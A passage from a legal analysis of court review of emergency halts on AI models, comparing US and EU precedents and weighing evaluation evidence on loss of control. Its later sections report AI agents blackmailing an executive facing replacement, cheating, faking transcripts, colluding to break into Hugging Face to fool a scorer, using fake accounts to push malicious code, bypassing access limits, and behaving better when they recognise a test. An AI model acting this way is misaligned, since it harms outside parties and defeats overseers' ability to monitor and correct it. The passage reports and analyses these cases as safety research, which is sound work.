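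As in the collider calculation, a very large feared loss can outweigh everything else, so a judge should use the formula only if the agency's account of the danger meets a minimum standard of plausibility. The formula also makes the danger depend on who wins the lawsuit, but the model remains just as dangerous if the agency loses because it failed to give notice.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with that last problem in *Hesai* by leaving the company on the list while the Pentagon gave it a proper hearing. A developer could likewise win its due process claim and still have to keep its system offline.

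#### Why the stay may settle the case

Courts are slow compared with AI development. Anthropic filed its emergency motion in Washington on 11 March, and the judges took 28 days to deny it. They heard the case on 19 May, which was quick by their standards, but the judgment came more than six months after the designation. In that time, a developer may have replaced a halted model.

Even a ruling on a stay can come too late. The June export order lasted 18 days, so on the Washington timetable it would have ended ten days before a decision on the stay. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the export order and she had moved at the same speed, her ruling would have come one day before the order ended, and the seven-day pause would have outlasted the order.

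A developer that loses its motion has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the agency offers. If the developer wins, a later ruling for the agency may come too late to be useful. For example, if the court suspends a ban on publishing a model's weights, the developer could publish them that afternoon, and a later ruling could not undo the release. A court should therefore be much less willing to suspend that part of a halt than the part covering a hosted model, which the developer can switch off again if it loses.

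### Between a full halt and none

A judge can suspend part of a halt and leave the rest in force. Where the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies, a court may postpone an order "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury" and attach conditions. Export control law excludes that provision, so a court reviewing an export order would have to rely on its general powers.

Partial access under supervision is the most obvious compromise, and Commerce adopted a version of it in June when it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. For a model that might escape, a judge could allow use on isolated computers, with a person approving each action and the agency receiving the logs. The developer could then keep some customers and continue studying the model. But if the evidence suggests that the model deceives people who monitor it, clean logs would not be reassuring, and only the physical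 isolation would still offer much protection. A judge would also need a technical expert to report on whether the developer was complying.

A quick review helps both sides. The mining law's deadlines of five days for a first answer and 30 days for a hearing would suit a halt fairly well, because the agency should already have its test results and the developer can respond quickly. But if repeating the tests takes several weeks, a very short deadline might force the judge to decide on the first results alone.

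Congress could also change who has to go to court. A statute might let officials halt a model for 14 days without a court order, about as long as a temporary restraining order can last when the judge has not heard the other side, and then require them to ask a judge for more time. The government would have to justify the halt, and the developer would no longer have to show that it was likely to win. The main drawback is that a judge with no technical training would have to decide quickly, and might lift the halt on a dangerous model because the agency's lawyers argued the case poorly.

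Some developers would want the government to renew a halt only if it had new evidence. That would stop an agency from extending a weak order indefinitely by repeating its first memorandum. But a dangerous model does not become safe because 45 days have passed, so the same evidence should be enough to renew the halt if the original tests were sound and the developer has changed nothing.

A better rule would require the agency to support renewal with evidence about the current model once the developer had fixed the fault, offered a workable restriction or produced good test results that contradicted the agency's finding. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a new finding for each renewal. It could support this rule if judges refused to let the agency resubmit the old finding with a new date.

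## Emergency measures and precaution in European courts

Authorities in the European Union can often restrict a product without showing that a danger is imminent. Under the precautionary principle, they may act while scientists still disagree about whether the risk is real. But some EU laws on emergencies require stronger evidence, and in 2013 a German court held that a state had unlawfully shut down a nuclear plant where no accident had happened.

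### Precaution as a legal test

The leading case is about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to add to animal feed to make animals grow faster. Danish scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that a related group of medicines would stop working. Danish doctors did not yet use those medicines, and the scientists acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health.

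The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition agreed there was no immediate risk in Denmark and did not think the Danish data justified a ban. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, banned virginiamycin in feed anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the EU's lower court (now called the General Court) to annul the ban.

Pfizer lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Segnana (2002) explained in *The Precautionary Principle* that the judges did not require conclusive evidence of the risk, but they ruled out a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Experts first have to assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, as thoroughly as they can with the available data. Political bodies then decide how much risk the public should accept.

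The Council could reject its committee's conclusion because the committee only gave advice, but the Council needed reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with the committee's opinion. The Council had a new study on live rats, and researchers had observed resistance to antibiotics around the world. The court also gave weight to the practical irreversibility of resistance.

A regulator that feared loss of control could rely on the point about irreversible harm. The rule about expert advice might cause it more trouble. To restrict a model that outside evaluators had found to pose little risk, the regulator would have to answer them with technical reasoning of similar quality.

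In a 2018 judgment on insecticides (available on BAILII), the General Court said that a precautionary measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and consistent with similar measures. Authorities also may not aim for "zero risk" or require proof that no risk remains before they lift a restriction. A regulator therefore could not keep a model offline until its developer proved that the model would never escape.

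The consistency requirement would have mattered in the June dispute over Fable 5. If other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic said, an EU regulator would have had to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's.

A provisional restriction on a developer may last a long time, even though precautionary measures are supposed to be open to revision. EU food law requires authorities to review such measures within a reasonable time, and the Council described the virginiamycin ban as an interim measure. But the EU never restored the product, and from 2006 it banned all antibiotics used to promote growth.

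### Acting on incomplete evidence

The 2018 judgment was about neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides. The European Food Safety Authority had found high acute risks to honeybees from several uses of three of these chemicals, along with many gaps in the data. The European Commission restricted all three in May 2013. Bayer argued that the Commission should have waited for a complete risk assessment and let the company fill the gaps.

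The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the Commission in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). It held that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the science is uncertain, and that the Commission did not have to wait for studies still under way. The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the chemicals still met the conditions for approval, and Bayer then had to show that they did.

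The Commission had also banned most spraying on leaves, although the food safety authority had studied only treated seeds and granules. The judges allowed this where the Commission could reasonably assume that the risks were similar. They accepted its argument that spray falls on the soil, where roots absorb the chemical and carry it up through the plant. The General Court had rejected another explanation, that the chemical travels down from the leaves, because both sides' studies were too weak.

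The same question would arise if a regulator tested one AI model and restricted another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a dangerous ability in one would be good evidence of the same ability in the other. Similar benchmark scores would be much weaker evidence that a rival company's model behaves the same way.

A Bayer spokesperson exaggerated in complaining that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence (Insurance Journal, 2021). On the day Bayer lost in the General Court, another manufacturer, BASF, won most of its case over the insecticide fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it. The Commission could have met this duty fairly easily, since in Bayer's case it was enough that officials had summarised the main findings of an industry study in a note to the responsible commissioner.

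### Emergency powers with a higher threshold

In 1998 the Commission approved MON 810, a maize variety genetically modified to resist insects. France and Italy later banned farmers from growing it, and both relied on an EU regulation that allows emergency measures when it is "evident" that an approved product is "likely to constitute a serious risk" to health or the environment.

France suspended planting in the winter of 2007–08. Monsanto, which had developed the maize, and several other companies challenged the ban in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice how much evidence the regulation required. In *Monsanto* (2011), the Court held that a government must establish urgency and a "clear and serious risk". The government needs new evidence based on reliable scientific data, and its risk assessment must be as complete as the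 circumstances allow. The Conseil d'État annulled the French ban later that year.

In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission for an emergency ban and sent it studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgent need but asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine the studies. Italy banned the maize in July without waiting for the authority's findings. In September the authority reported that it had found no new evidence to justify emergency measures.

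Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers grew the maize anyway. When Italy prosecuted them, the trial court in Udine asked whether the precautionary principle could justify the ban even if the risk was not evident and serious.

In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a government cannot use the general precautionary principle in food law to relax the stricter test for emergency measures. The general principle lets authorities act once they have identified a possible harm and scientists remain uncertain about it. The court explained that this principle covers all food, including products that no authority has ever examined, whereas MON 810, the genetically modified maize in the case, had already gone through an approval procedure.

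The commentary *Emergency Measures Against GMOs* interprets the ruling as reflecting a wish to keep scientific risk management under EU control. That concern would matter less if the Commission itself took the measure.

The lack of prior approval helps a regulator that wants to halt a general-purpose AI model. The EU does not approve these models before their release, so a developer could not argue that officials had already examined the danger. Under a licensing system, the developer of an approved model could make that argument, but it would not always succeed. In Bayer's case, which involved an ordinary review, the Court refused to require stronger evidence for approved chemicals than for unapproved ones. The maize cases came out differently mainly because of the wording of the emergency provision.

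### The shutdown of Biblis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's oldest reactors would shut down for three months while experts reviewed their safety. According to the parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2011), the decision covered the seven reactors that had started operating before 1980 and a newer one at Krümmel. Germany had 17 reactors in operation.

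The German states supervise nuclear plants, so the environment ministry of Hesse issued the orders for Biblis A and B on 18 March. No accident had occurred at either reactor. The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows a supervisor to suspend operation if the condition of a plant may endanger people or property through radiation.

The German authorities thought a suspicion of danger was enough to justify the shutdown orders. The Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, argued that they still had to assess whether there were grounds for suspicion, and had not done so for any of the seven older reactors. It concluded that the orders were probably unlawful. According to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, the states carried out the orders without independent advice on the safety of the plants.

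RWE, the company that owned Biblis, sued. The Hessian Administrative Court held on 27 February 2013 that both orders were unlawful, according to a parliamentary question by a Green politician, Dorn (2013), in *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig*. The court had three main objections:

- The ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the orders, as Power Magazine reported.
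- It had not established the kind of danger that section 19(3) requires.
- It had not properly exercised its own discretion about whether to close the plant.

On 20 December 2013, the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal. Gärditz describes the moratorium as hasty in a legal note on that decision, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*.

The government had better arguments, based on evidence about Biblis itself, but left them out of the orders. By 2002, experts had studied how older German plants would withstand a terrorist plane crash, using Biblis B as one of their reference plants. The earthquake risk at the site had also been disputed for years.

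An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if one company's model escaped and caused serious damage, because the public would want officials to stop similar models elsewhere. The accident would be a good reason to investigate those models at once, but officials would need to connect another company's model to the accident before halting it, for example by showing that it had the same faulty safeguard or behaved the same way in tests. They would also have to explain why the model could not keep running, perhaps with restrictions, during the investigation.

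On 30 June 2011 Germany's parliament passed a law that permanently closed the eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The Bundesverfassungsgericht largely upheld the law in 2016, accepting that parliament could respond to Fukushima without new findings about the danger of German plants. It also held that the companies were entitled to some compensation. A legislature may therefore change how much risk it accepts, but an official who uses an existing emergency power has to meet the conditions of that power.

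#### The claims for compensation

The ruling came long after the three months had ended, and Biblis never reopened. The ruling was still useful to RWE, which sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million. That claim appears to have ended without a judgment when the power companies dropped many of their lawsuits as part of a wider agreement on the cost of nuclear waste.

EnBW, which owned two of the other reactors, did not challenge its orders. In an April 2011 press release, it doubted that the moratorium was legal but said it would not go to court. It later claimed €261 million in damages and lost. According to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*, the judge said the company had failed to use "all legal means available to avert any damage".

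Under the German rule, a developer that negotiates rather than sues, as Anthropic did in June, may lose its claim for compensation, even if it cooperates to protect its relationship with the government. It could reduce that risk by filing a challenge while continuing to negotiate.

### Halting a model under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers dangers that have never caused a disaster. It defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health and safety, and its preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess.

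Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Several steps can come first:

1. The Commission can demand documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires it to state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
2. It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access to the model, including the source code.
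3. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

The Commission can skip the dialogue, and the act requires an evaluation showing "serious and substantiated concern" only before measures to reduce a risk. The act therefore seems to require the least evidence for a recall, even though that is the most drastic measure.

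The Commission could argue that legislators left the condition out on purpose, to let the Commission act quickly. The provider would reply that a recall cannot require less evidence than an order to improve safeguards. The provider has the better argument, at least where the reason for the recall is a systemic risk. EU courts require the least restrictive suitable measure, and the Commission could hardly show that better safeguards would be insufficient without evaluating the danger. A recall might need less evidence about danger if the only reason for it were the provider's refusal to follow the act's documentation rules.

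*Fidenato* does not settle the question, because Article 93 does not require a risk to be "evident". An EU court would probably apply the ordinary precautionary test. In the imagined case of the model that tried to copy itself to an outside server, the Commission could rely on a careful test of the model even if experts disagreed about what it would do in ordinary use. The theory that advanced models might one day resist control would not be enough by itself. The German constitutional court made much the same distinction in the collider case.

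The provider also has a right to be heard. The act adopts the procedural rules of the EU's general regulation on product safety checks, which require an authority to state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

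Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict the supply of a model on the market, but it does not mention training or use inside the company that built the model. If the main danger of losing control came from a model that the developer used only for its own research, the Commission might have no clear power to stop it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU courts have had no occasion to interpret that power.

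### Annulment and interim relief

A provider could ask the General Court to annul the measure, normally within two months, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission might object that Article 93 allows only a "request" and that EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. A court should still treat the request as binding, because a provider that refuses can be fined and would otherwise have to risk the fine to get a hearing.

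Customers would have more difficulty, because a company to which a decision is not addressed usually has to show that the decision affects it directly and in a way that sets it apart from everyone else. In the insecticide case, the General Court did not let Bayer challenge the ban on selling treated seeds, because it affected Bayer only economically, through its customers' decisions. A business such as Legion, which sued over the June export order, would probably fail in the EU courts because thousands of other customers would be in the same position.

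Filing a lawsuit does not suspend an EU measure. The provider has to ask the president of the General Court for interim relief and show a reasonable case on the law, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. In an emergency the president can suspend a measure provisionally before hearing the other side.

Irreparable harm is harder to prove in EU courts than in US courts. A company can claim damages from the EU for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so judges do not usually regard lost money as irreparable unless the company might not survive. Anthropic would have struggled to show that its survival was at risk in June because it had many other products, but a small developer with one model would have a better chance.

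Pfizer also asked for interim relief, but in 1999 the president of the lower court refused to suspend the virginiamycin ban, putting public health ahead of the company's commercial losses. The president of the Court of Justice upheld the refusal. A judge would probably also refuse to suspend an emergency halt on a model that might escape, provided the Commission had tested the model properly.

German law is more generous to challengers at this stage. A lawsuit against an official order normally suspends it automatically, unless the authority has declared the order immediately enforceable. The authorities had not done so in the reactor cases, which made it harder for EnBW to excuse its failure to sue. An authority seriously worried about an AI model would probably make that declaration.

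### European and US review compared

| | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Precaution requires a scientific basis for the risk. The emergency rule for approved maize requires a clear and serious risk. | Depends on the statute. Tests of imminence usually look at what is likely to happen before an ordinary proceeding could end. |
| Burden | The authority must support its concern. Where a product needs approval, the company must then answer reasonable doubts. | The challenger must show that the order is unlawful, and the agency must support it from the administrative record. |
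| Intensity | Judges look for a manifest error and check the procedure and reasons closely. | Judges usually apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test, but export orders face only ultra vires review. |

A government does not have to predict what will happen in the next few months to justify a precautionary measure. If it had good evidence of a serious but distant danger, it would therefore have an easier case in the EU courts than under a US statute that required an imminent risk. The US decision closest to the EU approach is probably *Ethyl*, which allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate lead in petrol without proof of actual harm.

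The burden of proof differs less than it may seem. The Commission must produce evidence first, and the burden passed to Bayer mainly because pesticide makers must show that their products deserve approval. The AI Act has no approval stage, so a court should not make a provider prove that its model is safe. But the Act does require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a court could reasonably expect them to explain their safety work.

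EU judges are about as reluctant as American ones to replace an authority's judgment on scientific questions with their own. According to the General Court's 2018 judgment, a company must offer enough evidence to make the Commission's assessment of the facts implausible. But the EU courts expect careful procedure in return for this deference, so they can strike down a measure for lack of an assessment even when the danger is real.

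The largest difference is in access to court. Congress could exempt export controls from ordinary review by statute, but the EU's legislature cannot do the same because the right to seek annulment comes from the treaties. The treaties do exclude most decisions on foreign and security policy. A European version of the June letter, issued under the AI Act without stating reasons, would probably have failed on that ground before the judges considered the danger.

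The end of an order also has a different effect in EU courts. In the insecticide case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company may continue its lawsuit after a measure has ended if the ruling could support a claim for damages. Anthropic could have used that rule to get a judgment on an 18-day halt, but probably not in time to bring its models back online sooner.

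## What evaluations can show about loss of control

Whichever court reviews a halt, the government has to connect the particular model to the feared harm. A claim that a model could cause a catastrophe by escaping control really contains five claims:

1. The model has the skills to act outside its operators' control.
2. It tends to act against instructions.
3. It has the opportunity, such as internet access or passwords.
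4. It escapes detection for long enough to matter.
5. It causes harm that nobody can reverse.

The disaster requires all five claims to be true, and testers can examine each one separately. The chance of the disaster is the product of the five probabilities, as long as each assumes that the earlier claims are true. Suppose officials put the probabilities for one model at 90, 20, 30, 10 and 5 percent. The product is 0.027 percent, or about one in 3,700.

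These figures are invented, and multiplying them can easily mislead, because a model skilled enough to escape is probably also better at hiding. If its chance of evading detection were 50 percent instead of 10, the risk would be five times as high. A monitor's success against less skilled models is therefore a poor guide to the fourth link.

The developer has an advantage here because it needs to break only one link, while the government has to support all five. For the same reason, an evaluator can distrust most of a company's safety work and still think the risk is low.

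### What models can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the skill in the imagined case of the model that copies itself to an outside server. It divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks, such as renting computers and stealing a model's weights. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts more than half the time. On the hardest versions, it did so in 9 families. It still struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would survive.

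Models have improved a great deal since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to a summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the best agents could handle tasks that take a skilled person more than two days, about the limit of what METR's test could measure. In its June progress report, METR (2026) added that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

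METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not make one highly robust. This distinction is important for a judge because an agent that runs unnoticed for an afternoon is still under control if staff can find it and switch it off, even though it has escaped supervision.

The evidence for this first link is the strongest of the five, because a model's success on a task proves that it has the skill. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, since it might have succeeded with another prompt or better tools.

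### What models tend to do

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the choice. The best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive 96 percent of the time. Anthropic reports that newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests, but its 2026 case studies include agents that altered records and hid a change to a program.

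Less dramatic misbehaviour is common outside such stories. In METR's four-company study, 16 percent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR (2025) had already found that models cheated even when they recognised that users didn't want it, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this. Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.6 recorded that the model had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

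Two experiments help explain where the tendency comes from. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

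This is good evidence that more training of this kind can make a model give more weight to its score. But the run included no safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs themselves. Siding with a grader is also very different from escaping. A government could cite the study to explain a model's observed misbehaviour, but not to prove that a finished product would misbehave.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that models could win by cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. Anthropic then ran the model in simulations in which another AI system supplied the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, and it was also willing to tamper with its own scoring.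 Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

That comparison makes it hard to blame the simulation alone. Anthropic can also point out in its defence that it had found and fixed many such tasks before training its real models. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the tasks for various faults. It admits that some faulty tasks still get through and that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

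None of these studies found a model with a settled aim of taking power from people. That helps the developer less than it might seem, because a model that strongly pursues a high score may attack whatever prevents it from getting one.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026 this happened outside a simulation, when agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings on the week of 7 to 13 July.

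OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.

The agents also tried to falsify their records. At least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts contained faked output. Greenblatt reports that the fakes were easy to spot and seldom seemed intended to deceive people rather than the scorer. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering the original transcripts.

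A second case involved Mythos 5, one of the two models Commerce restricted in June. AISI gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of these runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

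Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. That range describes Mythos 5 in this exercise, without safeguards, and is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary customers.

Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up connected it. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, which it calls motivated reasoning. It also blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

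Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes the mildest group of cases. Claude had sent a sensitive form through a real website, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around limits on access to data and web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The cases matter more than their small effects suggest because some happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

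| Incident | Skill | Tendency | Opportunity | Detection | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Shown | Shown, mainly to cheat a scorer | Agents got out of isolation | Agents left extensive records | Not shown |
| AISI test of Mythos 5 | Shown | Shown in 9 of 43 runs | Testers supplied internet access | AISI found and reported it | Not shown |
| Four Claude break-ins | Shown | Disputed, since testers had called it a simulation | Set-up mistake | Anthropic's first search missed one | Not shown |
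| October account | Shown for simple acts | Shown | Ordinary web access | Not shown | Not shown |

The incidents are strong evidence for the first three links, so a developer can no longer argue that its models would misbehave only in scenarios that researchers invented. But the pattern in the last column is equally clear, and it would be the developer's best argument against an order that predicted a catastrophe.

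The causes also differ between incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training produced them. Without that work, a court would know that the agents attacked Hugging Face but not whether the tendency behind the attack would also lead them to resist a shutdown.

### Opportunity, detection and lasting harm

Opportunity is the easiest link to check, because it depends on how people have set up the system. An inspector can find out whether a model has internet access and which passwords it holds. It is also the easiest link for the developer to break. After its October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

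A test environment may not match its design. Anthropic's review of its own test environments found several faulty set-ups that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside those environments. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to be isolated. A written policy that a model has no internet access is therefore weak evidence unless someone has recently tried to break through the barrier.

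The evidence on detection is mixed. In METR's four-company study, monitors caught more than 80 percent of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models are still relatively bad at hiding what they do from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

The protection an 80 percent catch rate gives depends on how many attempts the model makes. If a monitor has a 20 percent chance of missing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A developer would answer that it would stop the model after the first alarm, which is reasonable if the alarm comes before the harm and somebody acts on it. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes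 and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run until 2.5 hours after that.

Sometimes an incident goes undetected because nobody looks at the relevant records. One of the four Claude break-ins took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included this one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. The wider search found no further cases as serious. The model hadn't hidden anything, so the seven-month delay reflects the company's monitoring more than the model's ability to evade it.

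Monitoring may also get harder. AISI's tests of unreleased models suggest that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

There is almost no direct evidence on the fifth link, irreversible harm, and no responsible tester could produce any. After the July break-in, OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model involved, so people could still shut it down. Evidence for this link has to come from reasoning about what the model could reach, for instance whether it could copy its own weights to computers the company does not control.

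Harm could also become irreversible even if no model escapes. Anthropic defines the danger to include a model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. A company that relied on those results might release a dangerous successor months later. METR's four-company study left out this indirect tampering, so its fairly reassuring conclusion does not cover it.

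### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models as of 15 July, rated the risk as low. The closest thing to an outside assessment of the whole chain came in October 2026.

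In the August report's eight-part argument, Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm in secret. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour generally and that nobody had noticed. If such misalignment did exist, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

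The case therefore depends heavily on the first two points. For the second, Anthropic offered four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, its knowledge of how it had trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judged that each made hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could give strong assurance, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine at least the evidence from earlier models and from the behavioural tests.

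In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

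METR accepted that the first link in the chain was probably too weak to support a catastrophe, but found that the company had shown little about the second or the fourth.

A developer challenging a halt could cite this review. Independent reviewers who had read the internal report agreed that the risk was low, even though they criticised the report. Their criticism was that Anthropic had not proved its models safe, but they did not find the models dangerous. Under the approach in the Benzene case, the government would need a positive finding of significant risk, which this review does not contain.

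The government could quote the same pages. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that reassurance weakens each time the developer trains a more capable one. The reviewers also doubted that the company would notice when its models' limitations no longer kept them safe. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. This suggests that the main reason for considering the models safe was already weakening.

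So the date of the halt would matter a great deal. The review helps the developer more if the order targets one of the July models, but it helps the government if the order targets a clearly more capable model released the following spring. Officials would still need some evidence about the new model itself.

Either side could raise the review's limits. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change when the company checked the text.

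A review published in May reached another split verdict. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on tests of the model and partly on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

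### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test may therefore be very weak evidence of how a model would behave outside one.

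Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted from the system card, the safety document released with the model. The model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, and the company suspected that the model also detected tests when its output didn't mention them. Withholding a misleading score was honest, but it leaves a court without a score from these scenarios.

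The same doubt applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in a repeat of the hacking exercise, according to XenoSpectrum, but they disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test. After reading the system card for Claude Opus 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the general objection that if the model were deceptive, Anthropic would probably have observed much the same things.

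Researchers have three replies, one of which is to look inside the model. For *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent the thought of being tested. Misbehaviour increased but stayed somewhat below the level of earlier models. If the researchers found the right signals, this limits how much awareness of being tested could have made the model seem better behaved than it was.

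Another approach is to study real use, where there is no test to recognise. The October cases came partly from such use. If a developer examined a large random sample of ordinary work and found little misbehaviour, that would be much better evidence than a perfect score in a staged scenario, although a model might still misbehave less if it predicted that someone would read its transcripts.

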